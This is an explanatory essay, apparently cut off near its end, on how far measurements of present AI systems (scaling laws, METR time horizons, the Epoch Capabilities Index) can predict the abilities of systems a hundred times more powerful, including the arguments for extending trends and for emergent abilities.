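# How much present AI systems can tell us about systems a hundred times more powerful

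## What "a hundred times more powerful" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved so fast since 2020 that people who plan for it have to reason about systems nobody has built. They usually start from existing systems. Researchers test these, find that they do X, and argue that systems a hundred times more powerful will do Y. Y can be X on a larger scale, or something no present system does. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from huge collections of it. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

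"A hundred times more powerful" can mean able to complete tasks that are a hundred times longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now complete about half of the tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, where the answers are checkable. A hundred times 27 hours is 2,700 hours, or roughly sixteen months of full-time work, so a model a hundred times more powerful in this sense should manage a sixteen-month project about half the time.

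That calculation rests on premises that people seldom state. Some definite quantity has to grow a hundredfold, it has to map onto ability in a known way, and the mapping has to hold well outside the range in which anyone has measured it. If the quantity is the computing power used in training, a formula worked through below gives a 17-fold gain in task length, and the sixteen-month project shrinks to less than three months. Both results start from the same present system and differ only in which quantity grows a hundredfold.

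### The basic measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. It is an input, and the other measures are attempts to quantify what that input produces.

The simplest of them is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that was not in its training data. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next word, so lower is better. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that predict the loss from compute, model size and quantity of data.

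A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret than loss, but once the best models score near 100%, the scores no longer distinguish between them.

The time horizon, METR's measure, gets round some of this by expressing difficulty in human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the cleanest definition. Let p(t) be the chance that a given model completes a task that takes a skilled person time t. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half. METR's usual way of estimating it is to fit the curve

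log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

to the model's successes and failures, which puts the horizon at log₂ t = α/β. The time in question is the person's, and how long the model takes does not enter. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, comes out at about 4 minutes. The human times behind the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed are rougher than the formula suggests. METR typically had about four attempts per task and averaged the successful ones, and for 29% of the tasks it had to use an expert's figure instead.

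Last comes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, fits to many benchmarks at once. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They suppose that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) )

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With α_b = 1, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Nobody observes C, D or α. A computer adjusts all of them together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible, which in the 2025 version meant 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Overlap does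 the work here. Two models that never sat the same test can still land on one scale if other models link their tests.

Such a fit doesn't determine a zero or a unit, so Epoch AI chose them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65. A hundred times GPT-5's score is therefore 15,000 on one scale and 265 on the other, and neither number means anything, because only differences between scores can be informative.

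### Five readings of the multiplier

"A hundred times more powerful" can mean a hundred times the training compute. It can also mean a hundred times the effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a method that halves the compute needed counts as a doubling. The phrase can also describe a system that runs a hundred times faster or in a hundred times as many copies, or one with a hundredfold longer time horizon or a much higher score on an index like the ECI.

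These quantities grow at different rates. A quantity that grows g-fold a year takes ln 100 / ln g years to grow a hundredfold. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their day) has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 4.61/1.61, or about 2.9, years. A hundredfold increase is 6.64 doublings. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time of the time horizon at about 3.6 months, so a hundredfold increase would take about 24 months.

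Effective compute needs an estimate of how fast methods improve. Ho and colleagues get one by looking at families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. Within a family, ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute, k is the return to it, and b is the quality of the methods. With an average k of 0.168, the estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about 6-fold a year. Compute itself grows 5-fold a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows about 30-fold a year.

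By the same formula, a hundredfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 units of ability, about three quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on their scale. They also found that the time horizon closely follows exp(3.69 C − 4.58), where C is ability, so 0.77 units multiply the horizon by exp(2.86), or about 17. Multiplying the horizon by a hundred would take about 1,700 times the effective compute.

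For copies, the relevant rate is how fast the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls. Epoch AI finds that this cost has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it noted that a 5-point rise corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. By that measure, a hundredfold increase in the horizon corresponds to a rise of about 33 points, and the frontier has lately gained 14 points a year.

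| What grows | Time needed at these rates | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 100-fold, same methods | 2.9 years | about 17-fold |
| Effective compute, 100-fold | 16 months | about 17-fold |
| Copies for a fixed budget, 100-fold | 8 to 25 months | none |
| Time horizon, 100-fold | 24 months | 100-fold |
| ECI, up 33 points | 28 months | 100-fold |

If current trends hold, in 2.9 years training compute will grow a hundredfold, effective compute about 17,000-fold, and the time horizon more than 700-fold. A system with "a hundred times the compute" could therefore have 17 times today's horizon if methods stay fixed, or more than 700 times if they keep improving at the current rate. Many disagreements about what a hundredfold increase will bring may come from different assumptions about whether methods improve.

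A hundred copies of a system finish a hundred times as many separate jobs as one copy. Whether they can finish a job that one copy can't depends on how well the job splits into parts, which can't be inferred from the cost of running them.

The figures in the table are also less certain than they look. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth is fairly narrow, at 4-fold to 6-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes between 2.6 and 3.3 years. The return to compute is much less certain. Ho and colleagues had usable data on only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the estimates of k run from 0.12 to 0.20. The 17-fold figure could therefore be anywhere from 8-fold to 30-fold. Their estimate of progress in methods is even less certain, ranging from no gain to 50-fold a year, so the 16 months for effective compute could be anywhere from 10 to 34.

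The horizon's doubling time depends on the period one fits. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 196.5 days over the whole record and about 131 days from 2023 onward. A hundredfold increase takes 3.6 years at the first rate, 2.4 years at the second, and two years at the latest rate. The number of ECI points per doubling also seems to have fallen, from 5 to about 4, since the index gains 14 points a year while the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

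Multiples are more reliable than absolute lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed the trend, carrying the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final figures. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow, so the 2,700-hour project might be as short as 1,200 hours or as long as 6,200.

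Chained conversions are even less accurate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that forecasters inferred from ECI scores with the figures that OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. Part of that gap surely reflects the difference between test tasks and office work rather than the conversion, but anyone who converts an index to a horizon and then to a job description should expect errors of this size.

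### Whether ability comes in units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues against taking these scales at face value, as the discussion so far has done, because no measure of AI ability has equal units. Each degree on the Celsius scale is the same increase in temperature, so it makes sense to talk about rates and accelerations. The Kelvin scale also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing is twice as hot as another. Saying that one system is a hundred times more powerful than another requires a scale like Kelvin, and Lewis thinks AI research does not even have one like Celsius.

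His reasoning relies on two links, one between a score and what the test measures, and one between that and the ability we care about. Loose links are enough for ranking. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better. To infer how much better from the scores, both links have to be nearly lawlike, and for AI neither is.

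He then compares loss to reaction time in people, which can also be measured precisely, but answering twice as fast does not make anyone twice as clever. Effective compute measures how little compute a developer needs to match an earlier model, not how much more capable a model would be with ten times as much effective compute. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumed S-curve, and a different curve would fit the data about as well. The index also puts benchmarks on a common scale only if all of them, from chess puzzles to coding, follow a curve of the same shape, which Lewis sees little reason to believe.

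Benchmark design can also affect the ECI, because people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Ho and colleagues found that measured progress roughly doubled in speed from about April 2024. Lewis points out that many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around then, just as developers began training models for such reasoning, and that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the measured acceleration might therefore come from the change in tests. He calls this far from conclusive, which seems right, since the same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up. Still, the 14 points a year behind the table may partly reflect the tests.

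Lewis's sharpest example concerns the time horizon, which has a true zero and a unit everyone understands. METR estimated it at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that the error bars are wide for horizons that long, but any exponential curve produces similar comparisons. He suspects the growth is exponential because the time people need rises so steeply as tasks get harder for them. An adult recalls a times-table answer at once but might need weeks to learn enough to answer a doctoral exam question.

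He also notes that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks completed, so a hundredfold increase corresponds to about 40 percentage points. If one model completes 40% of the tasks and a later one completes 80%, the later model has twice the score, a hundred times the horizon and 33 more points on the ECI. No fact about the two models makes one of these figures the true size of the difference.

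Rankings mostly survive this objection, and so do very rough comparisons of gaps, since people can often tell a large step from a small one without a scale. Quantities with natural units also survive, as long as one wants the quantity itself. In chess, "a hundred times stronger" means exactly odds of 100 to 1 against one's former self, or 800 points on the Elo rating scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay, makes much the same complaint about benchmark scores. It counts three measures as natural: the speed-up that people get from AI help, the profits an AI agent earns, and time horizons. Lewis is warier of time horizons because he accepts hours as a unit of human labour but doubts that they measure ability. He ends up thinking that economic measures are the least bad.

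The best reply is that forecasting does not need equal units. One reader of the Y-axis essay asked, in effect, why a warped scale should matter if the line on it has stayed straight. A forecast that the ECI will rise 33 points can be tested whatever a point represents. Readers replying to Lewis's essay added that thermometers made from different materials also disagree between their fixed points, and that engineers judge a measure by what it predicts. Another said that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis.

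This reply successfully defends the claim that "the index will reach 183", but not the different claim that "the system will be a hundred times as capable". The second claim also requires an account of what a system at 183 can do. Lewis argues that forecasters tend to assume this link by choosing a threshold, such as a month-long horizon, without establishing what it means. Extrapolation can be unreliable even when a quantity has natural units, as revenue does. The same reader who told Lewis that the metric builders agree with him observed that, if the revenue trend continued, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would earn as much as the rest of the world economy combined in about three years.

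Nguyen and Fithian partly tested this by asking whether equal multiples of human time mean equal steps in difficulty for AI systems. They roughly do over most of METR's range, but not between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are almost equally hard for models whatever their length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale also depends on an assumed curve, so Lewis could fairly object that they compared one scale with another. Still, their result shows that a hundredfold increase in task length means different increases in difficulty at different places on the same chart. The tasks they studied stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason in advance why longer ones should follow the same pattern. The 2,700-hour project is about 90 times as long as the longest of those tasks.

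### Four views of the hundredfold

People who argue from present systems to far stronger ones fill these gaps in different ways. Some think the measured trends have been regular enough that extending the fitted line gives the best guess about a system a hundred times more powerful. Others expect new abilities that smaller systems lack entirely and that can't be predicted from those systems' scores. A more skeptical group expects models to get better at what they already do, but at a steeply rising price and with the same weaknesses. Still others warn that systems may keep getting more capable without a matching improvement in their understanding of what people want, or in their disposition to act on that understanding.

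## The case for extending measured trends

People who extend the fitted lines have a long record to work from, given how young the technology is. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports results from language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Loss fell along smooth curves as the models, the data and the compute grew, and some of those curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase would add two more, which is a modest extension on a logarithmic scale, so anyone who expects the curve to break within that range needs a reason why it would break there.

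In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that gives a rough estimate of the chance that a trend will continue. Suppose a regularity has held over n orders of magnitude, nobody knows where it ends, and the present is no more likely to lie near its end than near its start. The chance that it holds for another m orders is then n/(n + m). For the loss curves, with n = 7 and m = 2, that gives 78%. METR's time horizon has grown about 50,000-fold, from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 27 hours, so n is 4.7 and, with m again 2, the chance is 70%. The rule leaves out anything known about causes, such as how much text or money is left, so these numbers are only a starting point.

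The other half of the case is that some extrapolations proved correct. Developers have used small models to predict the properties of models a hundred or more times larger before training them. The strength of the case depends heavily on which properties they were predicting.

### How loss falls with scale

Kaplan and colleagues summed up the effect of compute in a plain power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

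L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. A hundred times the compute divides the loss by 100^0.05, or about 1.26, which reduces it by 21%. The loss can't keep falling towards zero, as the formula implies, because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of training will reveal whether a stranger's next sentence is about Tuesday or Wednesday. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten somewhere, but they couldn't tell where from their data.

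Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. A/N^a is the extra loss from a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from finite data. A and B set the size of those two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. The 2022 values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

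Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, because each parameter is used in about six operations per token. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data therefore take a hundred times the compute. The parameter term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, about 2.2, and the data term by 10^0.28, about 1.9, while the floor does not change.

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built, is a convenient starting point. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows the hundredfold step from there, first with the 2022 values and then with a later set.

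| Fit | Model | Floor E | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2022 | 100 times the compute | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 2024 | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 2024 | 100 times the compute | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

On the 2022 values, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss (the part above the floor) but cuts total loss by only about 6%. Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicted a 21% cut. Both formulas fitted their own data closely. They differ mostly in whether they include a floor, which hardly affects the results until one extrapolates far beyond the data.

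The 2024 values come from *Chinchilla Scaling*, in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the original data from a published figure and refitted the formula. The 2022 constants fit those points poorly, and their error margins were implausibly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues would have needed some 600,000 training runs to get margins that narrow, and they had probably done fewer than 500. In the new fit, a is 0.35 and b is 0.37, so a tenfold increase in data divides the data term by 2.3 instead of 1.9. The reducible loss shrinks faster, but there is less of it because the floor is higher. Total loss falls by about 4%. After the hundredfold step, the reducible loss is 0.124 in the older fit and 0.069 in the newer one, so two fits to nearly the same experiments differ by almost a factor of two in how much room for improvement would remain.

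The re-fit also changes the advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data. Under the 2022 exponents, a developer with a hundred times the compute would minimise the loss by using 8 times the parameters and 12.5 times the data. Under the re-fitted exponents, the developer would use 10.6 times the parameters and 9.4 times the data, close to the equal split that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended based on two other methods. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended roughly 30 times the parameters and 3 times the data.

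This history can reasonably be counted as evidence for extrapolation. The advice changed a good deal and the constants changed somewhat, but loss kept falling smoothly. Chinchilla was itself a test of extrapolation. The largest runs in one of the three methods used to design it took 3 × 10²¹ operations, and Chinchilla took about 190 times as many. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters and used about as much compute, but Chinchilla beat it on nearly every task in the comparison.

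### From loss to task scores

A forecast of loss falls short of a forecast of ability. The fall from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the model gives the actual next token about 13% more probability, on a geometric average. We can't tell from that figure where the improvement lies. It could be spread thinly over punctuation and stock phrases, or concentrated in the few tokens that determine whether a proof or program is correct.

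In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models by their loss on general web text and by their scores on six hard reasoning benchmarks. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. On one reading-comprehension test, models trained on the web collection C4 improve faster or slower as their loss falls than models trained on a rival collection, RedPajama, depending on whether the loss is measured on web pages or on computer code.

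The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that OpenAI made from smaller models. For the first, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The second forecast concerned skill on 23 short programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark and used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI predicted the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over the problems, rather than the pass rate itself. On this measure, a small model that goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000 shows a clear gain, although a user would call it useless at either rate. OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished, and they were close to the actual results.

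These two results are the best evidence for extrapolation, and both reach well past a hundredfold. But both come from one company, OpenAI, which chose to publish them, picked the measure because it changes smoothly, and used the same training method for all the models. When OpenAI sorted the HumanEval problems by difficulty, GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On a reasoning test in the same report, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

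How typical is the coding result? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had argued for predictable scaling. They checked whether each task's score followed the simple form

y = a exp(c x) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the task. On 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, it did. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to fit. Where the score jumps or turns, there is a structural break, a point beyond which the formula that fitted the earlier data no longer holds, and small models can't reveal what lies past it.

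Results also varied between studies of the same task. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, using some of the same training data. On three of those tasks, the groups found different trends. Scores on a common-sense quiz rose smoothly for one group but rose and fell for the other. The groups' setups differed in details that one would expect not to matter, such as the number of answer choices.

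Some of these objections to extrapolation have decent answers. The 39% figure is how often the points lie near a simple curve, not how often a forecast fails. The models are small by current standards, and small models often score at chance, where there is no trend to find. One of the three inconsistent tasks, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss; a trend appeared over the wider range. Averages over many tasks are also far smoother than results on single tasks. But whether a system a hundred times larger will be able to do a particular thing, such as design a working cyberattack, is a question about a single task.

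Three groups tried to do better in 2026. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to continue the curves instead of fitting a formula. They trained it on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each scored on 66 tasks along the way. For a new run, the network takes the task scores from the first fifth and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Its predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a conventional S-curve, even though the S-curve was given the true future loss. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the result 77.6% of the time. It worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, well beyond the sizes it was trained on. However, the network was always given the first fifth of the large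 model's own run, so this isn't quite a forecast from small models to large ones.

Patel and colleagues kept the formula but replaced the loss with measures of how well a model predicts an expert's written solution, token by token. These include whether the expert's next token is among the model's top few guesses and how uncertain the model is at that point. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the correct next step highly, so these measures improve smoothly during training even while the task score is zero. Over an 18-fold range of compute, forecasts of task scores made from these measures early in a run had about half the error of forecasts made from loss or compute. Extrapolation seems to predict rankings more reliably than scores, and the method worked over a wider range when it was used to choose training data. Models with 4 to 90 million parameters were enough to rank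 25 candidate datasets for a model with a billion parameters, using about a ten-thousandth of the usual compute.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how well models can perform with a given amount of compute once developers have done their best with the later stages of training. From thousands of publicly available models, they estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute, and fitted an S-curve through those points. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics. They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually a quarter later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Because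 the share can't exceed 100%, this means only that no more than about 4% of newer models beat a line that 2% were supposed to beat. In mathematics, the line kept moving up as developers found better ways to train models of the same size.

| Forecast | What it started from | Reach in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss of GPT-4 | smaller models, same methods | 10,000-fold | close |
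| OpenAI, GPT-4 on 23 coding problems | smaller models, same methods | 1,000-fold | close |
| Hu and colleagues, 66 tasks | first fifth of the same run | 5-fold | off by 2.0 points on average |
| Patel and colleagues, task scores | early part of the same run | 18-fold | about half the error of older methods |
| Zhang and colleagues, best attainable scores | models of the previous period | none | held on 4 of 6 benchmarks |

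None of the 2026 methods was tested on forecasting scores across a hundredfold increase in compute. Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared only models within the same range of compute. OpenAI's forecasts reach furthest, but they cover only one loss and one small set of problems.

Even a perfectly regular benchmark trend can't continue past the maximum score. In early 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add 24 points, taking a model from 60% to a plausible 84% but a model at 80% to an impossible 104%. If scores instead follow an S-curve from 25%, the score for guessing, to 100%, with a maximum slope of 12 points per tenfold increase, the model at 60% would reach 82%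 and the one at 80% would reach 93%. The line and the curve are nearly indistinguishable in the middle of the range, so years of good fit there provide little evidence about which one is right near the top.

An S-curve keeps predicted scores from exceeding 100%, but its forecast for a system a hundred times more powerful is nearly uninformative, because any strong model will score somewhere in the nineties, whatever else it can do. The time horizon appeals to extrapolators mainly because it has no such ceiling.

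### The time-horizon trend

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, from picking out the right kind of file in a few seconds to research problems that take a full day or more. Skilled people made over 800 timed attempts, and the researchers ran each of 12 leading models about eight times on every task. The models' 50% horizons, plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, rise along a straight line. In the later version of the paper, which includes OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

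Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any individual point on the line because the choice of tasks affects it less. Tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in how hard they are for models. A set that happens to contain easy ones inflates every model's horizon by a similar factor, which moves the whole line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

METR tested whether the trend held under different conditions. Requiring an 80% success rate cuts the horizons to between a quarter and a sixth of their length but hardly changes the doubling time, which is 204 days. Messier tasks, such as those with less clear feedback, were harder than tidy tasks of the same length, but scores on both rose at about the same rate. Growth was also exponential on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of real bug reports, but the doubling time there was about 70 days, compared with 143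 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same year.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The measured time horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%, that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change mainly to the new tasks, which probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, so the shorter doubling time doesn't mean that models had started improving faster. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions of the set share 155 tasks, so their results don't independently confirm each other. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had been successfully timed with people, and the times for the rest are estimates.

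By May 2026 the best models were too capable for even this set to measure well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) using new and harder tasks, little more than half the 207 days in the original paper. Extending the original trend had put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours and growing at the latest rate, the horizon would reach that length around September 2027.

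Whether the trend has held therefore depends partly on what counts as holding. Growth has stayed at least exponential since 2019, but extending the straight line drawn in March 2025 would have underestimated later results. Changes in the tasks explain some of the gap, though nobody can say exactly how much. People who extrapolate the trend usually take the error as support because it points towards faster progress. But it also shows that the slope can nearly double within two years, so the slope might also fall that quickly.

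Outside reanalyses have mostly supported METR's view that its estimate of the growth rate is more reliable than its estimates of individual models' time horizons. ErnestScribbler reworked the human task times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed more. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that half the people fail looks easier than it is, and accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible bias could affect the growth rate as well. If METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, so recent models have longer horizons than METR's chart shows and the true growth is faster. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

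Nguyen and Fithian checked the statistics by estimating each model's ability from its whole pattern of successes and failures, on a scale that isn't expressed in hours. After rescaling, these abilities nearly matched METR's published horizons, so the steady climb does not seem to result from measuring difficulty in human time. But the check used the same models and the same 228 tasks, and human time still played some part in the estimates of difficulty.

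Their reanalysis also shows that a 50% horizon partly reflects a mix of tasks the model reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. When a model attempts the same task several times, it succeeds every time or fails every time in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if every task of a given length had the same odds of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near its own horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at roughly a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A system with a horizon of 2,700 hours would presumably also complete some sixteen-month projects reliably and never complete others, but the trend can't be used to predict which.

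Trends differ in other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) converted results from existing benchmarks into time horizons. In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the horizon doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen grew about as fast but were 40 to 100 times shorter. Self-driving improved at only 0.6 doublings a year, and a hundredfold improvement at that rate would take eleven years. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, which supports extrapolation, but a hundredfold improvement can evidently arrive many years earlier in one field than in another.

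All of these forecasts assume that the curve is exponential and will stay exponential. METR compared alternatives on the data up to March 2025, and an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejected the logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because the data show no slowing, and without any slowing the ceiling can't be estimated.

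That is a sound reason not to fit a logistic curve, but it doesn't show that no ceiling is near. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls below the exponential rate by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling were twenty times the present horizon, growth today would be only 5% slower than exponential. Nobody could detect that slowdown in a doubling time that moved by 20% when METR changed its tasks, yet the horizon would never grow a hundredfold. An extrapolator can answer that the same argument could have been made in 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. A ceiling of twenty times that would have been 80 minutes, and o3 passed it two years later.

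## The case that greater scale brings new kinds of ability

Some researchers think that trends normally break as systems grow, so a forecaster who only extends existing trends will miss the changes that matter most. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued this in January 2022 in the essay series *More Is Different for AI*. The title comes from a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a large quantity of something can behave in ways that a small quantity does not.

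Steinhardt uses "emergence" for changes in kind that come from having more of something. In one of his examples, a large amount of uranium packed densely enough starts a nuclear reaction, though a little does nothing special. Similarly, a molecule as long as DNA can hold a genome, while small molecules can't usefully store information, and water is wet although no single molecule of it is. He reserves the term "phase transition" for sharp changes, such as the one in uranium. Other changes are gradual, like the division of labor, which developed as populations grew large enough to support people who neither farmed nor hunted.

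Physicists could also calculate in advance how much uranium a self-sustaining reaction would need. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, and the reaction sustains itself once those neutrons split, on average, at least one more atom. The change was new in kind and sudden, but predictable. People who expect new abilities from scale often treat three independent claims as one: that abilities change in kind, that they change suddenly, and that nobody could have predicted the change.

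Steinhardt drew four cases from the history of machine learning. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars, and cheap storage made it practical to learn from large collections of data. Around 2015, faster hardware made deep neural networks practical. They perform worse than simpler methods when data and compute are scarce, and much better when both are plentiful. In 2020, GPT-3 could translate after a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 5 to 25 between the versions with 100 million and 400 million parameters. The 2021 case is grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but starts to get new ones right only after about 100,000.

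The gaps between these cases shrink from about 20 years to 5 to 1, so Steinhardt argued that anyone who trusts trends should expect them to break increasingly often. He conceded that selection and recency had probably influenced his list, but offered to bet on more such breaks. A bigger weakness is that the cases are so different. Cheaper storage and faster hardware changed which methods researchers used, while grokking comes from training one network for longer. Only the GPT-3 case closely resembles predicting a larger system from a present one of the same design.

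Steinhardt called extrapolating from four cases "pretty sketchy", so he also looked to other sciences to estimate how common emergence is before considering AI. He found emergence in physics, economics and especially biology, which he considers the closest match because evolution, like training, builds complicated things out of simple parts by optimization. A fruit fly's eye has 16,000 cells and can barely detect objects, so a much smaller eye would hardly work as an eye. This survey changed his views about as much as the four cases did.

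But a list of examples doesn't show how often greater scale produces new behavior. Adding water to a tank or sand to a heap usually produces more of the same, and a proper estimate would have to count those cases too. The survey makes it reasonable to expect some new behavior from a hundredfold increase, but we can't use it to estimate the probability of any particular ability.

### Reasoning from several anchors

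Steinhardt also argued in the series that well-chosen experiments on present systems can reveal a lot about later ones. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, he recommends reasoning from several reference classes, which he calls anchors, because each is biased in a different way.

Current AI systems are the obvious starting point for forecasts, but they can't show abilities they lack. To help fill that gap, a forecaster can list what people do well and AI systems do badly, and expect later systems to catch up. The list doesn't show when that will happen, and it tempts people to assume that a machine will resemble a human in other ways too.

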